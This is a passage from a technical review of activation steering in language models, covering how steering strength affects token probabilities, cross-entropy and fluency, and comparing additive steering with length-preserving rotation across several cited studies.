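| 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At α = 1, the model predicts exactly as it would after a lowercase context. Above α = 1, its predictions match no context in the data, and "a" takes probability from the other lowercase letters too. As α grows, a user would see more of the concept but less variety, until the output is a string of "a".

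As steering strength α grows, most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M under the current probabilities. Steering steadily raises that average, which passes each token's M in order of the tokens' log-odds. In the example, the Greek letters peak at α = 0.5, "c" at about 0.8 and "b" at about 1.2. Only "a", which has the highest M, keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this pattern in general. Off-target tokens always peak before target tokens, because in this model their M is zero or negative while target tokens have a positive M.

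The probability of the target concept as a whole only ever rises, roughly along an S-shaped curve. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds, like the Greek letters, eventually disappears. (The paper's text says that such a concept returns to its unsteered probability, but its formula gives a limit of zero.)

### The cost in cross-entropy

The same model gives a formula for the damage. For small α, steering raises the cross-entropy on the training data by about

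½ · (average variance of M) · α²

where the variance is over the model's own next-token probabilities in each context, and the average is over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so the curve is level at α = 0 and rises on both sides.

This repeats the KL calculation, but uses the actual variance instead of the worst case that Azizi and colleagues used. The damage is small if steering multiplies the probabilities of all likely tokens by similar factors, and large if those factors differ widely.

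In the nine-token example, adding the steering vector once raises the loss by 1.70 nats on uppercase text, 0.65 on lowercase text and 0.48 on Greek text. The increase on uppercase text is mostly the intended effect of steering toward lowercase. Lowercase text needs no steering, so the vector pushes the probabilities past their natural values, to those in the table's row for α = 2. A steering strength that suits other prompts can therefore raise the loss on a prompt that already expresses the concept.

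Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering can't improve a perfectly trained model's performance averaged over everything it has learned. They conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance, which is too strong for real models, because these aren't perfectly trained and researchers test them on particular texts. In the experiment by Turner and colleagues, mild steering improved predictions of wedding sentences and left predictions of other sentences about the same.

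### Tests on eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on models from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The results were clearest for cross-entropy loss, which formed a U-shaped curve around zero steering in every model when measured on a million tokens of web text.

As α increased, the probabilities of most individual tokens rose and then fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. The main plots track the eight tokens that are most probable at α = 200, and with steering at middle layers most of these belong to the target concept. The plots therefore support the predicted rise and fall but provide little evidence for or against the claim that off-target tokens peak earlier. With steering at the last layer, the tokens that dominate at high strength are the ones with extreme log-odds,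 but with steering at intermediate layers they generally aren't. This mismatch with the simplified model is consistent with its main omission, the layers between the steered state and the logits.

To measure the concept as a whole, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped, but less regular for early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. Some dipped in the middle. In one case, the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of the early rise that caused the dip. In others, the output degenerated as a hyphen or a full stop became the most likely token. Under the judge's original instructions, any word linked to the concept counted, so even gibberish could score high.

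### Very large displacements

In the simplified model, the cross-entropy keeps growing as α increases. In the real models it levelled off, and the reason is normalisation. Apart from the trained multipliers and a constant factor, RMSNorm(h + αv) is the steered state divided by its length:

(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by α gives

(h/α + v) / ‖h/α + v‖

As α grows, h/α shrinks to zero and the fraction approaches v/‖v‖, which does not depend on the hidden state h and so contains none of the information h held about the prompt.

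How fast this happens is easier to see with two prompts. Suppose their hidden states are equally long and at right angles to each other and to the steering vector. Adding the same displacement to both turns them toward each other:

| Relative strength | Angle between the two steered states |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90° |
| 0.5 | 78° |
| 1 | 60° |
| 2 | 37° |
| 10 | 8° |

Even at a relative strength of 2, the highest that Luo and colleagues tested, the hidden states for the two prompts are still easy to tell apart at the next layer, although they have moved closer together.

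For the whole network, the argument needs one more step, because each later layer adds its own update. The final hidden state is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of all updates after the steered layer. Every update starts from a normalised input, whose size is limited whatever α is, so R(α) can't grow beyond a fixed bound. The term αv can, and it eventually outweighs the rest. After the final normalisation, the logits approach

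W · RMSNorm(v)

where W is now the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. For a large negative α, −v takes the place of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues state the result for steering at every position. The argument works separately at each steered position, but it doesn't cover unsteered ones. If the user steers only the first few tokens, later tokens keep their own hidden states and some of the context survives.

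Reaching the limit also takes a larger α than the table suggests, because αv has to outweigh the later layers' updates as well as the original state. At GPT-2-XL's rate of growth, the final state is roughly 3.4 times as long as the layer-20 state, so a displacement twice as long as the layer-20 state is only about 0.6 times as long as an unsteered final state. Text can therefore break down well before the context has vanished, and the limit alone can't explain damage at the strengths people normally use.

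At a large steering strength of α = 200, the most probable next tokens after steering toward evil included "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous". In the limit, the next-token probabilities are the same regardless of the prompt and what the model has already written. If the user steers every generated token, the model then samples each one independently from the same distribution, or repeats a single token if it always chooses the most probable one.

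## How well does distance from natural states predict the loss of fluency?

The usual explanation of steering damage is that greater strength moves hidden states farther from natural ones, later layers process these distant states less reliably, and perplexity rises as a result. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which proposes steering only a random selection of tokens, gives this explanation in full. Its evidence is that perplexity and repetition get sharply worse beyond a certain strength, which the paper takes as a sign that generation has left the manifold of natural states. This inference assumes that distance and damage are linked. Testing whether distance predicts damage requires measuring the two separately.

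Steering displaces a state by αv, so its distance from the original state grows in proportion to α, but its distance from natural states in general does not always grow with α. If we steer a state from one of the two clusters in the earlier example, at −10, toward the other, at +10, its distance to the nearest centre rises until halfway, falls to zero after a displacement of 20, and then grows without limit. We can therefore use strength as a proxy for distance from natural states only once the state has passed the last natural states on its path.

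How reliably the later layers process a hidden state is harder to measure, because researchers can't read reliability directly from the state. In the most explicit attempt so far, they infer it from the output.

### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, split the effect of steering into two parts. Preference is how strongly the model leans toward the target concept, and utility is whether it can still produce a coherent, relevant answer. For each prompt they need two ready-made answers, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing review of the same restaurant. With L₊ and L₋ for the model's total loss on the two answers, the definitions are

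preference log-odds = L₋ − L₊

utility log-odds = ln[(e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋)) / (1 − e^(−L₊) − e^(−L₋))]

Since e^(−L) is the probability of an answer, preference compares the two answers with each other, and utility compares the pair with everything else the model could write. The losses in this example are invented:

| | L₊ | L₋ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1.48 |
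| Moderate steering | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1.48 |
| Strong steering | 4 | 7 | 3 | −3.93 |

Moderate steering swaps the probabilities of the two reviews, which changes preference without changing utility. Strong steering further increases the preference for the glowing review, but makes both reviews improbable.

Utility in this sense is a kind of fixed-text loss. For long answers it is nearly the same as minus the loss on the more probable of the two. It can also fall without any damage. If steering makes the model prefer a different glowing review, in perfect English, both reference answers lose probability and utility drops. (Xu and colleagues also allow the average loss per token in place of the total. Two answers with an average loss of 0.5 nats then count as 0.61 each, which adds up to more than 1 and leaves the utility log-odds undefined.)

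### The validity-decay model

To explain how the two quantities change with strength, Xu and colleagues assume that natural states lie on or near a manifold, that later layers decode a state less well the farther it is from that manifold, and that stronger steering moves states farther away on average. They call the quality of decoding validity and give it the formula

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / w)^(−p)

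(They write m for α.) This is a rational quadratic, a bell-shaped curve with long tails. It equals 1 at α₀, the strength at which the steered state is supposed to cross the manifold. The width w is large if the steering direction runs along the manifold and small if it cuts across, and p sets how fast the tails fall. Positive and negative strengths each get their own α₀, w and p. The two log-odds are then

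utility = β · D(α) + b

preference = (aα + c) · D(α) + b′

where a, b, b′, c and β are constants to fit. Utility depends on strength only through validity. Preference at first rises in a nearly straight line, because the vector points toward the concept, until the decay in validity bends the curve.

Xu and colleagues tested these formulas at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using questions about psychopathic traits, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench. They scaled two kinds of trained weight changes as well as steering vectors, and got similar curves. Preference rose in a straight line, then bent and flattened. Utility peaked near zero strength, declined on both sides, and then levelled off.

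The formulas fit well, with R² (the share of variation a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most cases. With steering vectors, R² ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 for preference and from 0.97 to 0.99 for utility.

### A good fit without a measured distance

These R² values are weaker evidence than they look. The utility curve has eight adjustable parameters and the preference curve has nine. An average over many prompts changes smoothly as α increases, and a curve with eight parameters can fit almost any smooth rise and fall. More importantly, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves against steering strength and never measured how far a hidden state was from a manifold, so the fit can't confirm that distance causes the drop in utility.

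In a harder test, they fitted the curves to one set of prompts and used them unchanged on another. For steering vectors, the utility curves still fit well in 17 of 18 combinations of model, dataset and training method, with R² of at least 0.96. In the remaining one, R² was 0.37. The preference curves fit less well, with R² from −0.14 to 0.99. (A negative R² means that a flat line at the average would have predicted better.) Some curves for weight changes failed completely, with R² as low as −12. So if you know how a steering vector lowers utility on some prompts, you can predict its effect on utility for similar prompts fairly well from α alone.

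The position of the peak doesn't fit the manifold interpretation well. Xu and colleagues report that a slight push in one direction sometimes raises utility, and suggest that the unsteered state may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold". But unsteered states are the natural ones, so if a steered state can have higher validity, then validity isn't closeness to natural states. A simpler explanation is that a small push makes the reference answers more probable, much as Turner and colleagues' wedding vector improved predictions of wedding sentences.

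The same curve also follows from RMSNorm, without any manifold. Suppose the displacement αv is at right angles to the hidden state h. The original state's contribution to the next layer's input then shrinks by the factor

‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + α²‖v‖²) = (1 + α²/w)^(−1/2), with w = (‖h‖/‖v‖)²

This is the formula for D with α₀ = 0 and p = 1/2. For a hidden state of length 10 and a steering vector of length 1, the two contributions to the rescaled state, as fractions of its length, are:

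| α | From the original state | From the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The middle column falls as utility does. The right-hand column follows the three stages of the preference curve, rising almost in a straight line, then bending, then flattening. This calculation covers only what the next layer receives, and the rest of the network could easily complicate it. Still, the rival explanation, that a large displacement overwhelms the prompt's influence, predicts the same shapes as the manifold explanation, so a high R² doesn't distinguish between them.

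Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design SPLIT, a method for training steering vectors (and weight changes) that keeps the loss low on both reference answers while widening the gap between the two losses. On AxBench, SPLIT vectors for Gemma scored 1.65 out of 2 on the combined measure, compared with about 1.56 for the best alternative and 1.06 for difference of means. The training objective has no term for distance from natural states, so this gain would make sense even if the manifold explanation were wrong.

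### Displacement and cross-entropy in the same experiment

Herbster and colleagues did measure displacement and text quality together, in the experiments where a system prompt tells Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive and steering tries to undo it. They compared uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token, with two methods that move only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. One is the method that moves such tokens to a fixed target projection. The other mirrors them. If a token has projection ρ and the boundary is at m, the mirror method changes the projection to

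ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

At α = 1 this reflects the token across the boundary, and higher values overshoot. Suppose the dishonest average is 0, the honest average is 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is at 5. The three methods then move tokens to these projections:

| Before steering | Uniform, α = 1 | Target, α = 2 | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
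| 9 | 19 | 9 | 9 |

Uniform steering pushes a token that was already honest to nine standard deviations beyond the honest average. The other two methods do not move it, and the mirror method barely moves a token near the boundary.

At each strength the researchers recorded the average shift along the steering direction, in standard deviations from the honest or compassionate average, and the L2 length of the displacement. They also recorded the cross-entropy of the responses under the unsteered model with a well-behaved prompt, and the length of the responses. On Llama, raising the strength had these effects:

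| | Uniform steering | Target and mirror methods |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along the direction | grows throughout | grows slightly and stays far smaller |
| L2 length of the displacement | grows throughout | roughly constant |
| Cross-entropy, honesty | rises at higher strengths | lowest near the best setting |
| Cross-entropy, compassion | lowest near the best setting | lowest near the best setting |
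| Response length, compassion | rises sharply | no longer than the well-behaved model's |

Only uniform steering toward honesty follows the expected pattern, with distance and cross-entropy rising together at higher strengths. With uniform steering toward compassion, the displacement keeps growing while cross-entropy first falls and then rises, because the reference model expects compassionate text and steering at first provides it. With the other two methods, cross-entropy changes although the length of the displacement hardly does. (The constant length is odd for the mirror method, whose formula makes each token's displacement proportional to α. Perhaps fewer tokens fall on the wrong side of the boundary once the response has turned honest.)

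On Qwen, the shift under uniform steering reached about 50 standard deviations for honesty and 100 for compassion. Under the other methods, it reached about 15 for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion. Yet responses under those methods had much higher cross-entropy than the well-behaved model's own responses, and for compassion the cross-entropy fell as steering strength increased. The cross-entropy plausibly reflected leftover dismissiveness, which stronger steering removed, more than confusion in the later layers.

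The judge's coherence ratings avoid that problem, since the judge rated coherence separately from honesty and compassion. At the best settings of each method they were:

| | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 95 | 95 | 95 |

In three of the four rows, the ratings are within two points of each other, although uniform steering shifted the hidden states much farther. For Qwen and compassion, the best uniform setting was α = 3. The shift grows linearly with α and reached about 100 standard deviations at α = 5, so it was probably 50 or 60 at α = 3. The judge still rated those responses as highly as the unsteered model's responses to a compassionate prompt. The target method also aims far at times, such as 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average at its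 best setting for honesty.

The standard deviations are those of whole-response averages, which probably understate the spread among individual tokens and so make the shifts look larger. Herbster and colleagues also chose the best settings from those that kept at least 90 per cent of the unsteered model's coherence, so the similar ratings are partly a result of that selection. At higher strengths, uniform steering made coherence collapse on both models. Still, the ratings show that text can remain coherent after a very large shift along the steering direction.

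The exam results are more consistent with distance as a predictor. Honesty steering with the mirror method lowered Llama's MMLU score by only about 3 points, compared with about 16 for the target method, although both use the same direction and boundary. The target method moves a neutral token on the "dishonest" side all the way to the target, even if the token is just below the boundary. At α = 4, the mirror method moves it by eight times its distance from the boundary, which is very little if the token is close. The researchers didn't report displacements on the exam questions, so the difference in displacement is inferred from the formulas, but it fits the idea that larger displacements do more harm. In the honesty scenarios, the target method shifted states only about a third as far as uniform steering did, yet it lowered the exam score more, so displacement measured on those scenarios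 is a poor guide to damage on exam questions.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such mismatches. They divide departures from the natural distribution, which they call divergence, into harmless and pernicious cases. Divergence is harmless to many claims about a model if it lies in what they call the behavioural null-space, the set of changes that make no difference to the output for any of the inputs under study. A hidden state could move a long way in such a direction, and be far from every natural state, and the model would write the same text. (In a model with RMSNorm, a very long displacement in an otherwise ignored direction would still shrink everything else, so there is a limit to how far it could go.)

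Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but influence the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small example with difference-of-means steering. A hidden state has four entries, and three units each compute a weighted sum of them and replace negative results with zero:

unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

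unit 2: h₂ − 0.5

unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

If the three outputs add up to more than zero, the network answers A. There are two natural states for each class, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two B states gives the last two rows:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
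| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering makes the model answer A from both B states. The state ending in −0.5 produces that answer through unit 3, which no natural state activates, while the state ending in 0.5 produces it through unit 1, as a natural A state can. Both steered states are √0.75, or about 0.87, from the nearest natural state, so no threshold on nearest-neighbour distance could separate them.

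Grant and colleagues are concerned about harm to research. Someone who steers a model to learn how it normally works will draw the wrong conclusion if steering produces the right answer through a pathway the model never uses otherwise. A user who just wants the answer may not care. But a hidden pathway could also make an irrelevant word more likely. Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, where an altered state has no visible effect in one context but changes the output in another. So a steered model that writes well on the test prompts may still go wrong on others.

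Distance did predict performance in one experiment by Grant and colleagues. They trained interventions on a toy network that sorts artificial data into ten classes, using only some of the classes, and tested them on the rest. Across what appear to be 30 runs, interventions that moved states farther from natural ones did worse on the new classes, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variance. The runs probably also differed in training objective, and a better objective could have both reduced the distance and raised the accuracy, without one causing the other. Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence in general.

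### A test with planted pathways

Liu and Chen studied that question in September 2026. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, because nobody knows which successes in an ordinary model come from such a pathway. Each planted unit measures the input to a later layer along one direction, and switches on only when the value exceeds the highest one on any benchmark prompt by some margin. The models therefore behave normally on those prompts, but an intervention can switch the units on.

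The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations, including difference-of-means steering at a range of strengths. The prompts called for a choice between two words, such as "is" or "are" after a noun phrase, or "he" or "she" after a sentence about a king. When an intervention produced the intended word, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped, they counted the intervention as having succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

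They then checked whether wrong-mechanism successes lay farther from natural states than genuine ones. The score is again the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success lies farther away than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. At least some single units leave their natural range in the "visible" pathways, while in the "in-range" pathways every unit stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. The reported ranges cover all models and both tasks.

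| Measure | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later units | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |

The two local distances were often well below chance, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger move. Mahalanobis distance did well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen.

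The clamping test checks the later layers instead of the steered state. It reruns the model with each later unit held to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead over the alternative disappears. Its high scores on visible pathways are expected because clamping removes out-of-range values. The test was unreliable on in-range pathways, and for Qwen's pronoun task, none of the researchers' tests could reliably identify the successes that came through the wrong mechanism.

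The distances were equally poor at excluding harmless divergence. In a preliminary test on a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each distance threshold to catch 90 per cent of the interventions that depended on a planted pathway. These thresholds also flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the changes that had no effect.

Planted pathways are artificial, so they show what a distance measure can miss but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found almost no standard interventions that relied on out-of-range units, although their check would have missed nearly all in-range cases. The rank correlation between local PCA distance and the clamping score, averaged within each combination of model and task, ranged from −0.15 to 0.21. Distance at the steered layer was therefore a poor guide to unusual activity in the layers above it, at least for successful interventions. None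 of these results measure fluency directly, because the models chose a single word rather than writing text.

### Within one vector, across vectors and across layers

For one vector at one layer, distance predicts damage once the steering strength α exceeds its useful range. The curves of Xu and colleagues fall on both sides of the peak, and uniform steering in the experiments of Herbster and colleagues ends in collapse. But distance gives no information beyond α here, because the displacement is proportional to α. The experimenter still has to generate text at several strengths to find out where the damage begins.

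Perplexity is not always a good substitute for reading the generated text. In *Steering at the Source*, perplexity had no clear correlation with a judge's coherence ratings under persona steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell less in one direction than in the other. It followed coherence more closely in Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores stayed within 0.5 per cent of normal for every persona but one, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Herbster and colleagues, by contrast, found large losses on MMLU while responses remained coherent. A distance could therefore predict perplexity or exam scores perfectly and still predict fluency poorly.

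Between vectors, the same strength can do very different amounts of damage. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), researchers steered a model away from deception at layers 19 to 32 and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Some vectors came from the last token of the prompt and others from the tokens of the response. For fabricated answers under instruction, the results were:

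| Source of the vector | α = −0.5 | α = −1 | α = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 5.2 | 7.3 | 13.9 |
| Response tokens | 8.0 | 48.2 | 276 |

The response vectors did far more damage and were also less effective at changing the behaviour. Random vectors left perplexity close to its unsteered value. These differences are due entirely to direction if all the vectors had the same length, but partly to distance if the response vectors were longer. In the verbal-confidence experiment, a displacement of much the same size at the control position had no effect on the ratings, which also suggests that size alone is not enough to produce an effect.

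In one example that favours distance, *Creative Collision* (2026) steered a model toward the styles of two directors, separately and in blends. At high strengths the pure vectors raised perplexity to about 28 and 20, while blends at a strength of 2.0 stayed at 8 or 9. The paper attributes this to length, since averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter one. If the two are equally long and at right angles, an equal blend is 0.71 times as long, so at a strength of 2.0 it moves the hidden state as far as a pure vector at 1.41. According to the paper, the shorter displacement keeps states closer to the natural manifold. But a shorter displacement also drowns out less of the prompt, so the result fits both explanations. Comparing blends and pure vectors at equal length would show whether direction matters as well.

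The evidence is thinnest for comparisons between layers. Herbster and colleagues tested the same coefficients at all 80 layers of Llama. Uniform steering toward compassion worked best at layer 29, but high coefficients severely reduced coherence beyond layer 30. They also report that small changes in layer could sharply reduce performance under uniform steering. Hidden states usually lengthen by only a few per cent from one layer to the next. Relative strength therefore probably changes too little to explain a sharp drop between neighbouring layers, unless the gap between compassionate and dismissive states widens abruptly there. The best layers were 30 to 40 per cent of the way through Llama and about halfway through Qwen. A distance that is safe at one layer may therefore be unsafe a few layers later, or in another model.

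## Does the harm come from the change of direction or the change of length?

Adding a steering vector usually turns a hidden state toward the concept and also makes it longer. The distance between the original and steered states combines both changes, even though one may do far more harm than the other. If the extra length causes most of the harm, a simple remedy is to turn the hidden state without changing its length.

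### The case for rotation

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, move a hidden state along the shortest arc toward the steering direction:

h ← ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)θ) · ĥ + sin(tθ) · v̂] / sin θ

Here ĥ is the hidden state rescaled to length one, θ is its angle to the steering direction v̂, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover. The state is unchanged at t = 0 and points exactly along v̂ at t = 1. The state of length 100 in the earlier example started 87 degrees from v̂. Rotating it with t = 0.3 leaves it 61 degrees away, at a concept score of about 0.48. Adding a vector with α = 50 gave the same score but lengthened the state to 114, while rotation keeps its length at 100.

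One argument for rotation is that hidden states seem to encode concepts in their direction. You et al. ran Llama-3.1-8B on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At every layer, the average length of the hidden states differed by less than 1% between true and false answers, so length can't distinguish them.

*Angular Steering* also argues that RMSNorm removes the state's length anyway. This explains why turning the state is enough to steer the model. But if the length doesn't reach the next layer's attention, changing it can't harm that attention either, so RMSNorm doesn't explain why making the state longer would damage the text.

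### Rotation can ruin text too

*Angular Steering* compares two rotations that both preserve length. The first turns the hidden state in the plane that contains the state and the steering direction, which is also the plane in which adding the steering vector moves it. The second uses the same plane for every token. To define this plane, the researchers computed a candidate steering direction at each layer, chose the one most similar to the rest, and paired it with the main direction in which the candidates vary. This rotation changes only the part of the hidden state that lies in the plane.

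They steered six models in 10-degree steps around the full circle and used the unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the generated text. The table gives the mean perplexity over all angles, with the highest value in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane through the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
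| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The highest perplexities are more informative than the means, because repetitive text can have very low perplexity. This may be why the plane through the state has the lower mean for Llama-3.2-3B, although its highest value is about twice that of the fixed plane. At some angles, rotation in the plane through the state clearly damaged the text, and the researchers report that it often produced gibberish.

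The paper attributes the difference to unrelated features that happen to lie in the plane through the state. A simpler explanation is that the fixed plane limits how far a state can turn. Suppose the part of a hidden state in the fixed plane is a fifth as long as the whole state. Rotating that part by 180 degrees turns the whole state by only 23 degrees. In the plane through the state, the same rotation reverses the whole state, including everything the prompt contributed. Under either explanation, both rotations preserve length, so the difference in damage must come from direction.

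Spherical Steering can do too much as well. You and colleagues had two judge models rate answers to TruthfulQA questions for truth and for informativeness. They added a gate, which rotates a token only if it leans toward false answers beyond a set threshold, and rotates it more the further it leans. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, 96% of answers were informative without steering. When the gate allowed rotation by up to 60% of the angle, the share fell to 72%, and when it allowed the full angle, to 12%. The length of the hidden states never changed. (An uninformative answer can still be fluent, since "I have no comment" is a perfectly good sentence, so these figures don't measure gibberish.)

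At well-chosen settings, the method did better than addition. The product of the truthful and informative shares rose from 48% to 55% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for adding a difference of means. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 74% to 78%, while addition lowered it to 68%. You and colleagues credit the gains to preserving length, but the gate in their method may also contribute. When they removed it in Qwen, the quality of answers fell sharply once the rotation exceeded 60% of the angle, whereas with the gate it held up even at the highest setting. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) warns that the gate also complicates its own tests of gated rotation, because it can let one steering direction change the hidden states more than another at the same nominal strength.

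In one experiment, You et al. compared addition with rotation without the gate, matching the two by effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions among which a text's hidden states are spread. Steering lowers effective rank by pulling all the states toward the same direction. When both methods lowered it by similar amounts, rotation gave 8 to 10% higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two methods also distribute the turning differently among tokens. To isolate it, we need pairs of methods whose hidden states match in direction at every token and differ only in length.

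### Six methods on seven models

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* has two such pairs. The researchers tested four Llama models, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and steered each at a layer three-quarters of the way through. They built a difference-of-means vector from 256 pairs of texts for each of four datasets (TruthfulQA, two about sentiment and one about toxic comments).

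They first checked how much hidden states differ in length at the steered layer, using ten kinds of text. The table gives the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean.

| Model | Last token of the prompt | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, three chat models | 6–9% | 13–16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, two chat models | 7–8% | 11–14% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 53% | 21% |

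The researchers suspect that Gemma's hidden states vary so much in length because the model has extra normalisation steps after attention and after the feed-forward network. This variation means that natural hidden states don't lie near one sphere in every model. Rotation doesn't require them to, because it preserves the length of each token's hidden state.

Next, they trained linear classifiers to recognise the concepts from the hidden states. Classifiers given only the direction scored within 1 percentage point of those given the whole state in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45 and 58%, close to guessing. The direction-only result isn't surprising for Llama and Qwen, because their states already have similar lengths and rescaling them changes little, but it is more convincing for Gemma. These tests only show where the concept is,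 though, and a length that carries no information about sentiment could still affect how well the later layers work.

To separate the two changes, write the hidden state as

h = r · (c · v̂ + √(1 − c²) · w)

where r is its length, c is its starting concept score, and w is a vector of length one at right angles to v̂. The part along w holds everything in the state that isn't the concept, including most of what the prompt contributed. Below, γ is the target concept score and θ is the starting angle.

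| Method | New hidden state | Length preserved? | Same score for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | h + αv̂ | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | r · (h + αv̂) / ‖h + αv̂‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αv̂, with α set for each token to reach γ | No | Yes |
| Matched rotation | r · (γ · v̂ + √(1 − γ²) · w) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | r · (cos θ′ · v̂ + sin θ′ · w), with θ′ = max(θ − Δθ, 0) | Yes | No |
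| Scaled rotation | β · r · (γ · v̂ + √(1 − γ²) · w) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

The researchers call matched rotation "spherical steering". It brings every token to the same score, whereas the method of You and colleagues rotates each token through a fraction of its angle.

For each token, fixed and renormalised addition produce hidden states that point in the same direction and differ only in length, as do matched addition and matched rotation. Methods that don't set a score for each token reach the target only on average. The researchers measured damage with the perplexity ratio on 200 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103 and with accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

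### How much longer does addition make a state?

The norm ratio under matched addition follows from the fact that adding a multiple of v̂ doesn't change the part of the state along w. Before steering, that part has length r√(1 − c²). If the steered state has length R and concept score γ, the same part has length R√(1 − γ²). Setting the two equal gives

R / r = √((1 − c²) / (1 − γ²))

Matched rotation has to fit the concept into the original length, so it shrinks the part along w instead. For a state that starts at right angles to the steering direction (c = 0), the two effects are:

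| Target score γ | Norm ratio, matched addition | Part along w that remains, matched rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 71% |

The two methods hardly differ at low targets. At γ = 0.7, however, addition makes the state 40% longer, while rotation shrinks the part of the state outside the concept direction by 29%.

The formula also means that matched addition is a scaled rotation with its own β for each token. If preserving length protected fluency, perplexity would be lowest at β = 1 and rise on either side.

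### Longer states did less damage

It wasn't lowest at β = 1 when steering was strong. Matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than matched rotation at high targets, although every token pointed in the same direction under both methods. The researchers then varied β directly. These are the mean perplexity ratios:

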